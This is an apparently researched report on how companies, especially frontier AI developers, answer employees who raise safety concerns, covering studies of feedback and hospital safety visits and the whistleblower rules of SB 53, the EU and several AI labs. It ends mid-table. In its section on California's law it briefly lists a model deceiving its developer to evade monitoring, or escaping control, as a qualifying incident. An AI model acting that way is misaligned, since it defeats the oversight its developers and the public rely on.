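A stranger who sends a company an idea for a new yoghurt resembles the engineer in some ways. Both write voluntarily, depend on people they can't see, and can't easily tell, if they get no reply, whether someone considered their message or lost it. A bare refusal would settle that doubt for the engineer too, so the finding that it is better than no answer probably carries over.

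But the stranger can leave without losing anything, so a small courtesy may be enough to bring them back. The engineer has to keep working with the people whose judgement she questioned. She also thinks something bad may happen if she is right, and a reply in her own writing style won't reduce that danger. Experts at the US nuclear regulator who got formal answers to their Differing Professional Opinions could still feel that managers had punished them for dissenting.

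Managers and colleagues also respond less well to warnings about harm than to suggestions for improvement, according to Nieberle and Fladerer's review. Warnings are riskier to raise because they more easily make listeners defensive, and managers act on them less often. One study in the review found that colleagues spoke up in support of people who made ethical suggestions but not of people who raised ethical warnings. An employee who raises a warning is therefore likely to be refused more often than the people in these experiments, and to get less support from colleagues afterwards.

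### Three replies to the engineer

The engineer had asked the company to run the last four days of a ten-day test. In each version below, management decides against it.

| Reply | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Reviewed and closed | "We have reviewed your concern and closed it." |
| Refusal with reasons | "We will not run the last four days. The scores had been flat since day three, and two specialists expected nothing new." |
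| Refusal with reasons and a way to reopen | The same, followed by: "We will run them if anyone finds a fault in the test that could have held the scores down." |

"Reviewed and closed" gives her even less information than the bare rejections in the crowdsourcing data, because it doesn't mention the decision. She has to infer the refusal when the release goes ahead. She will probably count it as a full failure, and in the belief model one full failure is enough to stop her reporting.

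If she counts the refusal with reasons as only a quarter of a failure, her estimate stays at about 0.47 and she reports the next problem. She can also check the company's reasons. Suppose she knows that an update on day three made the test software cut off the model's longer attempts. The scores may then be flat only because the software was broken. She had no reason to mention the update before, because she didn't know the decision depended on those scores.

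When the reply explains how to reopen the decision, she knows which evidence would matter and can look for it. If she thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the company will keep its promise, reporting a fault in the test is worth 80 to her, twice the burden of reporting it. If she looks and finds nothing, she may also accept the decision more easily. None of these experiments tested such a reply. The nearest evidence is from Stack Overflow. Aaltonen and Wattal think the clearer notices there worked by making people less uncertain about what would happen if they tried again.

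People who aren't told what would change a decision may wait for different decision-makers. *From Rejection to Revival* (2025) studied applicants for grants from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder. They were more likely to resubmit a rejected idea when more of the committee had left, and they revised it less when the committee had changed. Resubmitting did not improve their chances. An engineer in this position might likewise wait and bring the same complaint to the next head of safety.

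Stating a condition can also cause problems. The company could choose one that nobody can meet, or the evidence could turn up only after the release. The engineer might keep a vaguer worry to herself because it falls short of the stated standard. She may also resent having to find the evidence in her own time. Nieberle and Fladerer cite research in which employees spoke up less, because of overload and regret, after managers accepted their suggestions but handed the work back to them. A fair version of the third reply would therefore give her access to the test, some hours to examine it, and a date before the release by which she should answer.

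### More reports without more safety

A company could use this research to write pleasant refusals and change nothing else, and some of the evidence suggests that this would keep people reporting. In the crowdsourcing data, people came back more often after a rejection written in a style like their own, whether or not it engaged with their idea. On Stack Overflow, clearer notices retained more people, but Aaltonen and Wattal found no evidence that individuals' questions improved. In Deichmann's research, employees who persisted mostly received more rejections.

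Extra reports improve safety only when they are right and the company acts on them. Suppose a developer gets 20 reports a year and acts on four, and better refusal letters raise the total to 30. If the extra ten are as good as the rest and get the same treatment, the company acts on six instead of four. If they resemble the reports it already refuses, it still acts on four, and its reviewers have ten more to read.

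One study in Nieberle and Fladerer's review linked speaking up to more workplace injuries where managers were not open to suggestions. Speaking up may not have caused the injuries, since people in dangerous workplaces have more to speak up about, but it evidently did not prevent them.

The objection is much weaker against refusals that give real reasons than against refusals that are merely polite. Lehmann and colleagues found that giving people reasons about their idea improved their next one. The engineer could correct a mistake in management's reasoning only because she had seen that reasoning. Keeping a person reporting through several correct refusals also has some value if her next report turns out to be the serious one. INSEAD Knowledge makes the same argument about people whose third or fourth idea may be the good one.

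A well-explained refusal could still do harm if the refusal is wrong. Most of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's 30 cases eventually took their concerns outside the organisation. An engineer who would have gone to a regulator after two months of silence might write a third internal report instead after receiving two thoughtful letters. If management has misjudged the model, people outside who might have acted on the warning don't hear it.

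## When does inviting and answering concerns breed cynicism?

When a company asks its staff for concerns, they expect a response. If none comes, they may trust the company less than if it had never asked. *Cynicism* is the belief that an organisation's invitation to speak up is insincere, or that its promises to improve will fail. It can go further than futility, the belief that reports change nothing, because an engineer can believe that without thinking the company is insincere.

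There is fairly good evidence that inviting concerns can do harm. In a randomised trial, hospital managers visited departments to ask about safety problems, and nurses became slightly less convinced that safety was improving. The evidence that answering concerns does harm is much weaker, and comes mostly from places where the answer was empty or the action taken was poor.

### A say without influence

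In the 1970s the social psychologist Robert Folger studied questions close to the frustration effect, in which having a say without influence feels worse than having no say. In his 1975 dissertation, he examined the combined impact of "voice" and improvement on people's sense of inequity, according to his CV (2025).

Consulting employees could breed cynicism when it changes nothing. An engineer who is asked for her view on a model, and then sees the company release it exactly as planned, may decide that the company asked only for show. If the company had consulted no one, she could have told herself that it never does.

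In the model of her decision, the value of being heard (h) would then be negative. Suppose she still thinks her next report has an even chance of success, so that p × V is 50, and the burden of reporting is still 40. If the sham consultation annoyed her enough to make h −15, the total is 35, which is less than the burden, so she keeps quiet. She would need better news about her chances to make up for the annoyance before she spoke up again.

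Other research on fairness suggests that a hearing usually helps people accept bad news. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed 45 independent samples in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* and found that a fair procedure made more difference to people's reactions when the outcome was bad. So an engineer would have more to gain from a fair hearing when the company refuses her request than when it grants it. This is compatible with the frustration effect if she first judges whether the hearing was real, since a hearing she considers a sham won't seem fair. *When Voice Matters*, Bashshur and Oc's review of what happens after people speak up, calls the effects "rather mixed".

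### Asking without meaning to listen

*Pseudo-voice* means inviting employees' views with no intention of considering them. In *When Employees Stop Talking and Start Fighting*, De Vries, Jehn and Terwel (2012) quote an operator at a textile printing factory who said of management's decisions, "it's already been agreed upon before they even ask your opinion". They studied whether employees speak up less when they think their manager does this.

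In one survey, 137 employees of a Dutch healthcare organisation, 42 per cent of those management had invited, rated how much opportunity they had to influence decisions, how far their manager disregarded their input, how often they spoke up, and how much conflict there was in their team. Employees who reported more opportunity also spoke up more, but this link was weaker among those who thought their manager disregarded their input. More opportunity was linked to more speaking up, and through that to less conflict, only among employees who rated disregard at 2.47 or lower on a seven-point scale.

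These results suggest that an opportunity to speak loses its benefit when employees think nobody considers what they say. They don't clearly show a backfire, which would require such employees to speak up less than people with no opportunity at all. The average rating for disregard was only 2.08, so few of the employees were very cynical. The questions were also about whether managers used employees' input, and a manager can fail to use it without having meant to deceive anyone. Because everyone answered only once, on one form, conflict in a team may have made people quieter, rather than their quietness leading to conflict.

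De Vries and colleagues also surveyed 14 managers, who rated their own disregard at 2.50, slightly higher than the employees rated it. They conclude that some pseudo-voice goes unnoticed, and that a manager could get away with it in a one-off decision but probably not repeatedly. With so few managers, this is a guess. They also warn that employees may suspect pseudo-voice where there is none, particularly if nobody tells them how managers used their input. This warning seems more useful for a company that acts in good faith. For example, the engineer whose report led to a new rule on early stops could become cynical if she never heard about the rule.

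A company can also give people a real channel but limit what it can achieve. Gaskell (2025) describes research by Holm, Fong and Anteby on puppeteers at Disneyland in California, who sought union representation in 2014 because of low pay and safety problems. By the time their contract expired in 2020, most of the puppet shows were gone. The researchers use the term "voice veneer" for cases where an employer appears to give workers a voice but limits its impact. This is one case, and it concerns bargaining more than reporting hazards, but it shows that workers can have a formal say for years without gaining much control over what matters to them.

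However, managers can respond poorly to concerns even when they are sincere. Psych Safety's *Voices Unheard*, a summary of research on how organisations fail to hear their staff, uses "deaf ear" for managers who hear a concern and discount it. Its example is Bundaberg hospital in Australia, where the obstacle was the standard of evidence that managers demanded. An article from Griffith University attributes the failure there to conflicts between professions, gaps between formal and informal ways of raising concerns, and institutional apathy. Staff whose concerns are discounted may well conclude that managers never wanted to hear them, even if the managers sincerely thought the evidence was too weak.

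### Managers who came to ask about problems

Many hospitals send senior managers to the wards to ask staff about safety. AHRQ's *The evolving literature on safety WalkRounds* (2014) notes that the agency and other leading organisations endorsed these visits after early evidence that they improved safety culture. *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around* (Tucker and Singer, 2013) tested them more rigorously. Tucker and Singer randomly selected 92 US hospitals for a study of patient safety, then randomly chose 24 of these for an 18-month programme of visits.

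Each round of the programme took about three months and concentrated on one department, such as intensive care. Up to four senior managers, including the chief executive and the chief nurse, each spent between 30 minutes and two hours there watching people work. They could also hold an open meeting where staff described safety problems. Afterwards, managers and some of the staff met to decide what to do about each problem. The researchers encouraged managers to tell staff what they had changed, so the programme included outcome feedback, at least in its design.

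Before and after the programme, random samples of nurses rated on a five-point scale whether quality and safety were improving. The average rating stayed at 3.8 in hospitals without the programme but fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in departments with it. After adjusting for hospital size, low starting scores and other differences, Tucker and Singer estimate that the programme lowered nurses' ratings by 0.17 points. The standard error was 0.08, so the true effect could plausibly range from almost nothing to a third of a point.

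This is the strongest evidence that inviting concerns can backfire, because the hospitals did not choose whether to take part. However, four of the 24 hospitals failed to complete the programme and 20 of the other 68 did not answer the second survey, although those that left had started with similar scores. The trial also measured what nurses thought of their hospital's progress, and nurses who see no progress can still report dosing errors.

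Tucker and Singer suspect that the harm came from asking for concerns and then not doing enough about them. In the average department, the visits and meetings brought up 19 problems and the hospital acted on 11, so it did not act on eight that staff had helped to identify. That explanation is plausible, but nurses may also have learned from the visits how much was wrong. A nurse who has just heard her colleagues list 19 problems might rate safety lower without feeling let down.

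### Which problems the hospitals solved

Within the programme, some departments improved and others got much worse. Tucker and Singer looked for reasons in the 24 departments that had scored their problems by severity, likelihood and how easy they were to solve. Nurses' ratings improved more where a larger share of the solved problems had been easy ones, which a hospital could fix within 30 days. A department whose share was 27 percentage points higher, one standard deviation, improved by about 0.27 points more. (Tucker and Singer's text gives a full point for this difference, but their own coefficient implies that a full point would require going from no easy problems to nothing else.)

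Solving the most serious and likely problems had no clear link with nurses' ratings, but these departments had solved 88 per cent of such problems on average, which left few unsolved ones for comparison. Ratings improved more where the hospital had made a senior manager responsible for more of the problems. A difference of one standard deviation in this measure went with about 0.18 points more improvement.

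These comparisons are correlations. Tucker and Singer assigned the programme at random, but each hospital decided what to fix and who should be responsible. Good management may have produced both quick repairs and contented staff. The overall share of problems a department solved was not clearly linked to nurses' ratings in this analysis, which counts somewhat against the idea that unsolved problems caused the harm.

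Their interviews give a better sense of how the harm might have come about. In one emergency department, staff had raised real problems, such as long waits for laboratory results. The manager then had them spend an entire meeting scoring the problems by priority, which left no time to discuss solutions, and the department solved none of the problems. In another hospital, a safety committee had to approve each problem before anyone could work on it. The hospital's safety officer said that if people "don't see resolutions, then it becomes a bone of contention".

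By contrast, managers in one of the most improved departments saw that a room was too small for two nurses to prepare medicines at the same time, and moved the work to a bigger one. A nurse there said that safety issues don't always get addressed the way you want, "but it still gets addressed". She seems to have accepted some refusals because she had seen managers act on enough other concerns.

If the finding about easy problems is right, a hospital could raise its nurses' opinion of it by buying storage carts while leaving the problem most likely to kill a patient unfixed. Tucker and Singer argue that small repairs help an organisation learn to solve larger problems, and that accidents often result from several small failures at once. They also say that hospitals need to work on both small and large problems. But an employee who has raised a grave concern will probably take little comfort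 from a list of small repairs.

### What feedback did in the same trial

*Going Through the Motions* (Tucker and Singer, 2010), an earlier paper from the trial, looked at feedback separately. It used answers from a wider range of staff about whether senior managers understood and supported patient safety. Hospitals in the programme reported how many problems they had identified, acted on and told staff about. On average, they had acted on 67 per cent and given feedback on about a quarter.

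Staff had a slightly better opinion of managers where the hospital had acted on more of the problems, and a slightly worse one where it had identified more. The share of problems with feedback made no difference overall, but among frontline workers more feedback seemed to go with a worse opinion. Tucker and Singer report −0.30 for this, but in their model that is the difference between frontline workers and the middle group, mainly supervisors, whose estimate was +0.17. The estimate for frontline workers is therefore −0.13 points when a hospital that gave feedback on every problem is compared with one that gave none. That is a small difference for so large a change, and feedback may not have caused it, because the hospitals chose how much to give.

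The feedback might have annoyed people because of its content. At a small rural hospital that Tucker and Singer call Pondview, managers acted on 91 per cent of problems and gave feedback on 83 per cent, yet it was among the three hospitals where frontline workers' opinion fell most. Many of these problems were the chief nurse's own criticisms of the staff. One nurse had left a book of medication records open in a patient's room, and the chief nurse's solution was to teach her the privacy law. When nurses complained that the computerised records were hard to read, managers said that the supplier would change them only if several hospitals asked, and did not look for a temporary fix. Another hospital in the bottom three gave feedback on 92 per cent of its problems but acted on only 17 per cent.

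Managers at the two most improved hospitals had recorded no feedback. One hospital had replaced old monitors in its operating rooms, which staff could see for themselves. But the records can't be complete, because Tucker and Singer describe managers at the other hospital telling staff which problems they were addressing. One staff member there praised the finance director for explaining which requests had to wait because of their cost. The feedback figures seem to leave out this kind of informal explanation, which might have helped.

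Single hospitals are also a weak basis for explaining the results. In the later paper, Pondview's medical and surgical ward was among the departments that improved most, while the operating department of the hospital that bought the monitors was among those that declined most. The two papers used different questions and different groups of staff, and the later one had only about five nurses per department in each survey. A few unusually happy or angry people could easily have moved a department from one end of the range to the other.

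### Why a survey found the opposite

*Providing feedback following Leadership WalkRounds is associated with better patient safety culture* (Sexton, Adair and colleagues, 2017) reports a much larger survey, of 16,797 staff at 31 hospitals in Michigan. It compares the quarter of departments where the most people had received feedback after managers' visits, 53 per cent on average, with the quarter where the fewest had, 5 per cent. The departments with more feedback scored better on 10 of 12 measures, including teamwork, safety and burnout. Some of the differences were large, up to 0.84 standard deviations.

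The survey question was whether people had received feedback about risks that were *reduced* as a result of the visits. Someone could truthfully say yes only if the hospital had reduced a risk and told them about it. A nurse who got a letter explaining why the hospital would do nothing should have answered no, as should a nurse who heard nothing. The survey therefore can't show whether telling people about a fix has any effect beyond that of the fix itself.

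Sexton and colleagues say they don't know whether feedback causes better working conditions or results from them. For example, senior managers may prefer to visit departments where they feel welcome. As in other surveys, a person's general mood could also affect all their answers. But workload scores did not differ between the two groups of departments, which suggests that mood is not the whole explanation. Four of the researchers worked for the company that runs the survey.

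Singer, who had helped run the trial, commented on these results in *Successfully implementing Safety WalkRounds* (Singer, 2018). She considers the link between feedback and good results "almost certainly real", but thinks feedback may simply be a sign that managers ran the visits well. She thinks it would be dangerous to conclude that feedback is enough, because superficial visits can make the safety climate worse.

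The two studies can both be right, because they make different comparisons. Suppose managers visit ten departments where staff start out giving their workplace the same average rating. In three departments, managers listen, fix things and report back, and ratings rise by 0.3 points. In the other seven, they listen but don't follow up, and ratings fall by 0.4. On average, the visits lower ratings by 0.19 points. Yet in a survey afterwards, staff who got feedback would rate their workplace 0.7 points higher than staff who didn't.

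Voluntary programmes can also look better than they are because the failures are left out of the figures. Tucker and Singer mention seven hospitals that had started an earlier programme of visits. The two that continued it for three years reported better opinions of safety among their staff, but results for the other five were not reported.

### Replies that would fit any report

A reply can be true and prompt and still not address the concern someone raised. Beecham, Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the report*, interviewed 14 clinicians in the maternity service of a large UK teaching hospital. Some were frustrated that their incident reports got generic answers, such as "we are recruiting", which did not deal with their concern. If a midwife reports that a transfer went wrong because nobody was free to take over a patient, she can't learn from that answer whether someone will be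 free on the next night shift, or whether anyone read her full report.

One midwife who had filled in many reports often wrote recommendations in the space provided on the form, but couldn't recall ever getting a response to them. The silence may have bothered her more than if the form had only had space for the facts. She still kept reporting. Beecham and colleagues did not measure whether generic replies made anyone report less, and the clinicians who volunteered for the study may have felt more strongly about reporting than those who didn't. The clinicians did say that constructive feedback and visible results motivated them.

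Employee surveys carry a similar risk on a larger scale, because a company asks everyone at once and can't answer each person. *Following Up on Employee Surveys* (Huebner and Zacher, 2021) reports that companies often neglect the follow-up, such as planning what to change, and that there is little research on it. A developer that asks all its staff whether they trust its safety decisions should therefore decide beforehand who will publish the results and who can act on them.

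### Conditions for a backfire

No experiment described so far shows that an honest answer is worse than silence. The hospital trial shows harm from a whole programme of asking for concerns, acting on them and answering them, but it doesn't separate out the effect of the answers. The evidence for the more specific conditions is weaker.

| What the organisation does | What may follow | Kind of evidence |
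|---|---|---|
| Asks for problems through a programme of managers' visits | Nurses are less convinced that safety is improving (Tucker and Singer) | Experiment |
| Asks, then leaves many problems unsolved | Staff resent having been asked (Tucker and Singer) | Interviews; correlations are mixed |
| Presents criticism of staff or superficial fixes as solutions | Frontline workers think less of managers (Tucker and Singer) | Correlation and interviews |
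| Seems to disregard what people say | An opportunity to speak no longer goes with speaking up (de Vries and colleagues) | Correlation |
| Asks after it has already decided | Employees see the consultation as a sham (de Vries and colleagues) | Interview |
| Sends generic replies | Clinicians feel that nobody addressed their concern (Beecham and colleagues) | Interviews |
| Misses its own deadlines | Staff may doubt the next promise | No direct evidence |

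The case against missing deadlines is mostly common sense. Slow replies did no clear harm to factory workers' next ideas, but breaking a promise is different from replying slowly. If compliance tells the engineer that it will finish by Friday and she hears nothing until the following month, she learns that she can't rely on its promises, as well as that it is slow. A company that can't predict how long a review will take would do better to promise a date for a status update than a date for a decision.

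When a company breaks a promise, admitting it and explaining why may limit the damage. The nearest evidence is about pay. Greenberg (1990) studied manufacturing plants that temporarily cut wages by 15 per cent. Theft by employees rose, but it rose less where managers explained the reasons for the cut thoroughly and sensitively. Employees there also felt less unfairly treated. The study is valuable because it measured theft as well as what employees said. But a temporary pay cut with a known end is easier to explain than a safety review that is repeatedly delayed, and a second or third explanation may convince people less than the first.

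## What must AI developers tell employees who raise concerns, and what do they promise?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest AI developers to run an internal process through which employees can report some safety concerns anonymously. Each person who uses the process must get a monthly update on the investigation's progress and the developer's response. The act added these requirements to the Labor Code in 2025 as section 1107.1 (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*, 2025).

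The law doesn't explicitly require the company to promptly acknowledge a report, share the reviewers' findings, or give reasons. If the company refuses to run the engineer's four extra days of trials, it could apparently comply by telling her that the investigation is over and that it took no action. This section of the law gives her no right to appeal. It requires updates as part of the anonymous process, so an engineer who raises the same concern with her manager in person may not be entitled to any.

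Researchers have hardly studied regular status updates, and none of the hospital, railroad or crowdsourcing studies isolated their effect. There is better evidence for giving reasons, which kept many more newcomers on Stack Overflow after a rejection.

At least once a quarter, the company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls this the most important feature of the process, because the board can see what worries employees and how the company responds. Quarterly sharing may also improve the responses, since a compliance officer will probably write more carefully if directors will read them.

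The institute expects the monthly updates to reassure employees that the company takes them seriously. It adds that an employee who finds the response insufficient can follow up, outside the company if necessary. So an update could be useful even if it doesn't lead anyone to report internally again.

### Who can use the California process, and for what

The law provides the process for *covered employees*, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes harm, and a loss of control over a model that causes injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring also counts if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

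It is unclear how many people this description fits. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only the members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. Courts may have to decide. The institute thinks all employees can probably use the process to report violations of the law, even if only covered employees can use it to report catastrophic risks. Contractors have no such right, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments to the bill for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards.

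An employee can use the process if she believes in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than a billion dollars of damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

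The engineer's team was testing whether the model could help someone plan a cyberattack. Because a human would be directing that attack, the risk falls outside the definition, however large the damage. If the test had been about biological weapons, she might qualify, but she would still have to believe that skipping four days of trials created a specific and substantial danger.

The second kind of concern fits her case better. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. If the framework requires ten days of trials, stopping after six may break the law, and she can report that. But if she accepts that the rules allowed an early stop and just thinks six days were too few, she probably has no right to updates.

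The law also lets an employee file an internal report if she acts in good faith, but the section protects her from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause to believe what she reported. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee could therefore use the process legitimately, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under the section if the company punishes her.

California can fine a company up to $10,000 for each violation of the state's whistleblower protections. A developer counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so for a large developer each fine is at most 0.002 per cent of a year's revenue. Lawsuits by employees are probably a stronger deterrent against retaliation, but an engineer is unlikely to sue over a missing update.

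A company counts as a frontier developer under the law only if it has also trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026 the institute found that only OpenAI was publicly known to meet both this threshold and the revenue threshold. That list has probably grown since.

### Other laws and the White House accord

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Like California's section 1107.1, it requires an anonymous process, monthly status updates and quarterly summaries for officers and directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these as going beyond California. The Illinois law's main effect on feedback will be to give employees in a second state a right to updates. New York's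 frontier AI law has no whistleblower provisions, according to the same article.

Congress had not passed a federal law on AI whistleblowers by August 2026. That month, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged Congress to expand the proposals under discussion. Koch leads the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI).

The White House has relied on a voluntary agreement. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Those standards could cover how a company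 answers its employees, but they would add little for employees who already have rights in California unless they also required companies to give reasons for their answers.

EU law comes closer to requiring an explanation. Under the 2019 Whistleblower Directive, a company must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. The directive defines feedback as information about what the company has done or plans to do in response, and why, so a company that takes no action should give its reasons.

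OpenAI's policy has an appendix that applies these rules in EU countries where it has at least 50 employees. The appendix extends protection to contractors, former employees, job applicants and others whom California's law leaves out. In the EU, an employee who reports a concern and sees no appropriate action within the legal time limits may also be legally protected if she then goes to the press. That gives the company a better reason to answer on time than a $10,000 fine does. But the rules cover breaches of EU law, so they too may not help an engineer who only disputes a judgement about risk.

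The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is looser. It lists signs of a healthy risk culture. One is that staff use internal reporting channels and the company acts appropriately on their reports. Another, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), is that the company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year. A company could show both signs without ever telling employees what happened to the concerns they raised.

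### OpenAI's two sets of promises

OpenAI's current *Raising Concerns Policy*, from January 2026, gives specific timelines for responding to reports of misconduct. The company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. It sends an update within 30 days of the report, unless there are extenuating circumstances, and shares the outcome once it has resolved the issue. For some complaints, such as harassment or retaliation, it may contact the person who made the report again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask whether anyone has retaliated.

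OpenAI's policy sets no deadlines for AI safety concerns. After its review, the compliance team may leave the decision with the people already making it, or take the matter to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI promises to tell the employee when the review has ended, but does not specifically promise to say which of these happened. The policy also does not list safety concerns among those that may lead to a later check for retaliation. Such a check might have been more valuable than another letter to experts at the US nuclear regulator who felt excluded from work after dissenting.

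OpenAI explains in the policy that the safety process "is not considered a formal investigation", because its purpose is to help the company make the best decision. That is reasonable for a disagreement about risk, where there may be no wrongdoing to investigate. However, California requires monthly updates on an investigation. If a covered employee uses the anonymous channel to report a danger that qualifies, OpenAI presumably can't avoid giving those updates by calling its work a review.

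AIWI noticed that OpenAI's policy doesn't mention monthly updates or quarterly reports to officers and directors. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do both anyway. But an employee who reads only the policy may not know that she can expect a monthly update, and may think it normal if none comes.

AIWI also criticises the policy for offering no appeal and no clear way for employees who disagree with an outcome to take their concern to the board's committee. It wants more evidence that the compliance team is independent and that OpenAI measures how well the system works. But it credits OpenAI with letting any employee use the anonymous channel for concerns under the California law. By AIWI's preliminary count, the new policy at least partly addressed eight of the 13 recommendations AIWI made on the 2024 version, including three of the five it considered critical.

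One of those criticisms was that the 2024 policy left feedback entirely to the company's discretion. OpenAI replied that it had already been revising the policy when the assessment arrived, so it is hard to tell how much influence AIWI had. But the company's promises did change. In a survey for the winter 2025 edition of the safety index, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no specific timelines for acknowledgement, updates or resolution. In the 2026 survey, it reported timelines of seven days for acknowledgement and 30 days for updates.

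AIWI and the Future of Life Institute both praise these timelines without noting that they apply only to reports of misconduct. The institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, gave OpenAI ten out of ten both for acknowledging reports within seven days and for giving feedback within three months. The policy sets no deadline for replying to an engineer who is worried about a model, though she might expect a reply within two business days after seeing those scores.

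Confidentiality doesn't fully explain why OpenAI promises so little detail to employees who raise safety concerns. In a post accompanying the policy, OpenAI (2026) notes that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. An engineer who already works with the relevant test results is bound by such an agreement, so the company could often explain its decision to her without making anything public. It would have to be more careful if the reasons came from a project she had no access to.

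### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic's public whistleblowing policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the first public version. Employees could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside service. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned that officer.

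Anthropic released an updated version to staff in February 2026 and to the public in March. According to Anthropic (2026), it adds reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about possible breaches. Before accusing anyone of breaking the RSP, an engineer could ask whether it requires ten days of trials. An informal question doesn't start an investigation, though, so she would still have to file a report to get one.

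Anthropic's policy lets the company correspond with an anonymous reporter and provides for quarterly updates to the board. But the published text sets no deadline for answering the reporter and doesn't require the company to tell them the outcome. The Future of Life Institute accordingly gave Anthropic ten out of ten for anonymous two-way contact, but zero for acknowledgement within seven days, for feedback within three months, and for appeals.

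These scores may not describe everything Anthropic promises its staff. The company told the institute it also has an internal whistleblowing policy, which covers potential violations of the law, company policies and its standards more broadly. That policy isn't public and may contain deadlines, but Anthropic seems to have left the survey question about timelines blank.

AIWI wanted to clarify with Anthropic, among other things, how the two policies fit together and how far the public policy covers research partners and contractors. AIWI called Anthropic the first frontier AI company to commit publicly to monitoring its reporting system, since the policy promises "ongoing monitoring, and both internal and external reviews". These reviews could produce some of the missing evidence about AI developers if reviewers ask people who reported concerns whether they would use the system again, but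 not if they only check whether staff followed the procedure.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind appears to have made the most complete promise, but only in its answer to a Future of Life Institute survey. In the winter 2025 edition, it said it acknowledges reports within seven days, sends updates within 30 and gives a final outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, the reporter may take the matter to the company's leadership or to outside bodies such as regulators. In the 2026 survey, the company reported no changes.

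The institute nevertheless gave Google zero out of ten for acknowledgement in 2026 and two for feedback within three months. It doesn't explain the difference. Google's public Code of Conduct describes where employees can raise concerns and forbids retaliation, but its more detailed policies are internal. The institute may have given little credit for the deadlines because nobody outside the company could check them. Employees who can read the internal policies can judge better than the institute can.

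Google also got five out of ten for appeals, the only score above zero among the nine companies. But the right to escalate after a missed deadline doesn't help an employee who got a prompt answer and thinks it is wrong.

Meta's Whistleblower and Complaint Policy is available to its staff and summarised in its public Code of Conduct. Meta told the institute that it is also developing protocols for reporting breaches of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework and "specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk", which is almost the wording of the California law. All such reports would ultimately go to its internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Meta described who will receive the reports but not what the reporters will hear back, and it scored zero for acknowledgement, feedback and appeals.

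xAI told the institute in the winter 2025 survey that it had a non-public policy with no timelines for acknowledgement, updates or resolution. The only kind of concern it said the policy explicitly covers was violations of laws and regulations. The other four developers also listed credible safety concerns that may not violate any specific policy. An engineer at xAI who thinks six days of testing were too few may therefore have no formal channel for saying so, let alone a right to an answer. xAI did not take part in the 2026 survey, so its policy may have changed.

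### When the answer would arrive

Suppose the engineer files her report on Monday 1 March and the company plans to release the model on 15 March. If OpenAI treated her report as a misconduct complaint, she should get an acknowledgement by 3 March and an update by the end of the month. California law would give her a first update by about 1 April, Google DeepMind's timetable would give her the final outcome by 30 May, and the EU directive would allow the company to wait until 8 June.

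Under all four timetables, she might not learn what the company decided until after the release. These deadlines suit reports of misconduct, where investigators need time to interview people and the finding is useful whenever it comes. They work poorly for a concern about a decision the company is about to make. For such a concern, a developer could promise to respond before the decision takes effect, even if only to say that the reviewers have not finished and the release is going ahead anyway.

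A company may well answer concerns faster or more fully than it has to. OpenAI's compliance team might reply to every safety concern the same afternoon, and Anthropic might explain every refusal in detail, but written policies can't show whether they do. The Future of Life Institute's scores can't either, because the institute gives a company zero wherever it finds no information. It also gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way contact, although OpenAI's policy says the compliance team can communicate with anonymous reporters through its Integrity Line.

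Published figures would show more about how companies handle reports in practice. The institute notes that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish annual statistics on whistleblowing. But all nine AI companies in its index scored zero for regularly measuring things like how reports turn out, how long investigations take and whether the people who made the reports are satisfied.

The table shows what each developer has promised in public or in its survey answers. California law also requires monthly updates when both the employee and the concern qualify.

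| Developer | Acknowledgement | Updates | Outcome | Reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, misconduct | Aims for 2 business days | Within 30 days | Yes, as far as privacy and the law allow | No promise | None mentioned |
| OpenAI, AI safety concerns | No deadline | Will follow up, but no deadline | Word that the review has concluded; more "to the extent appropriate" | No promise | None mentioned |
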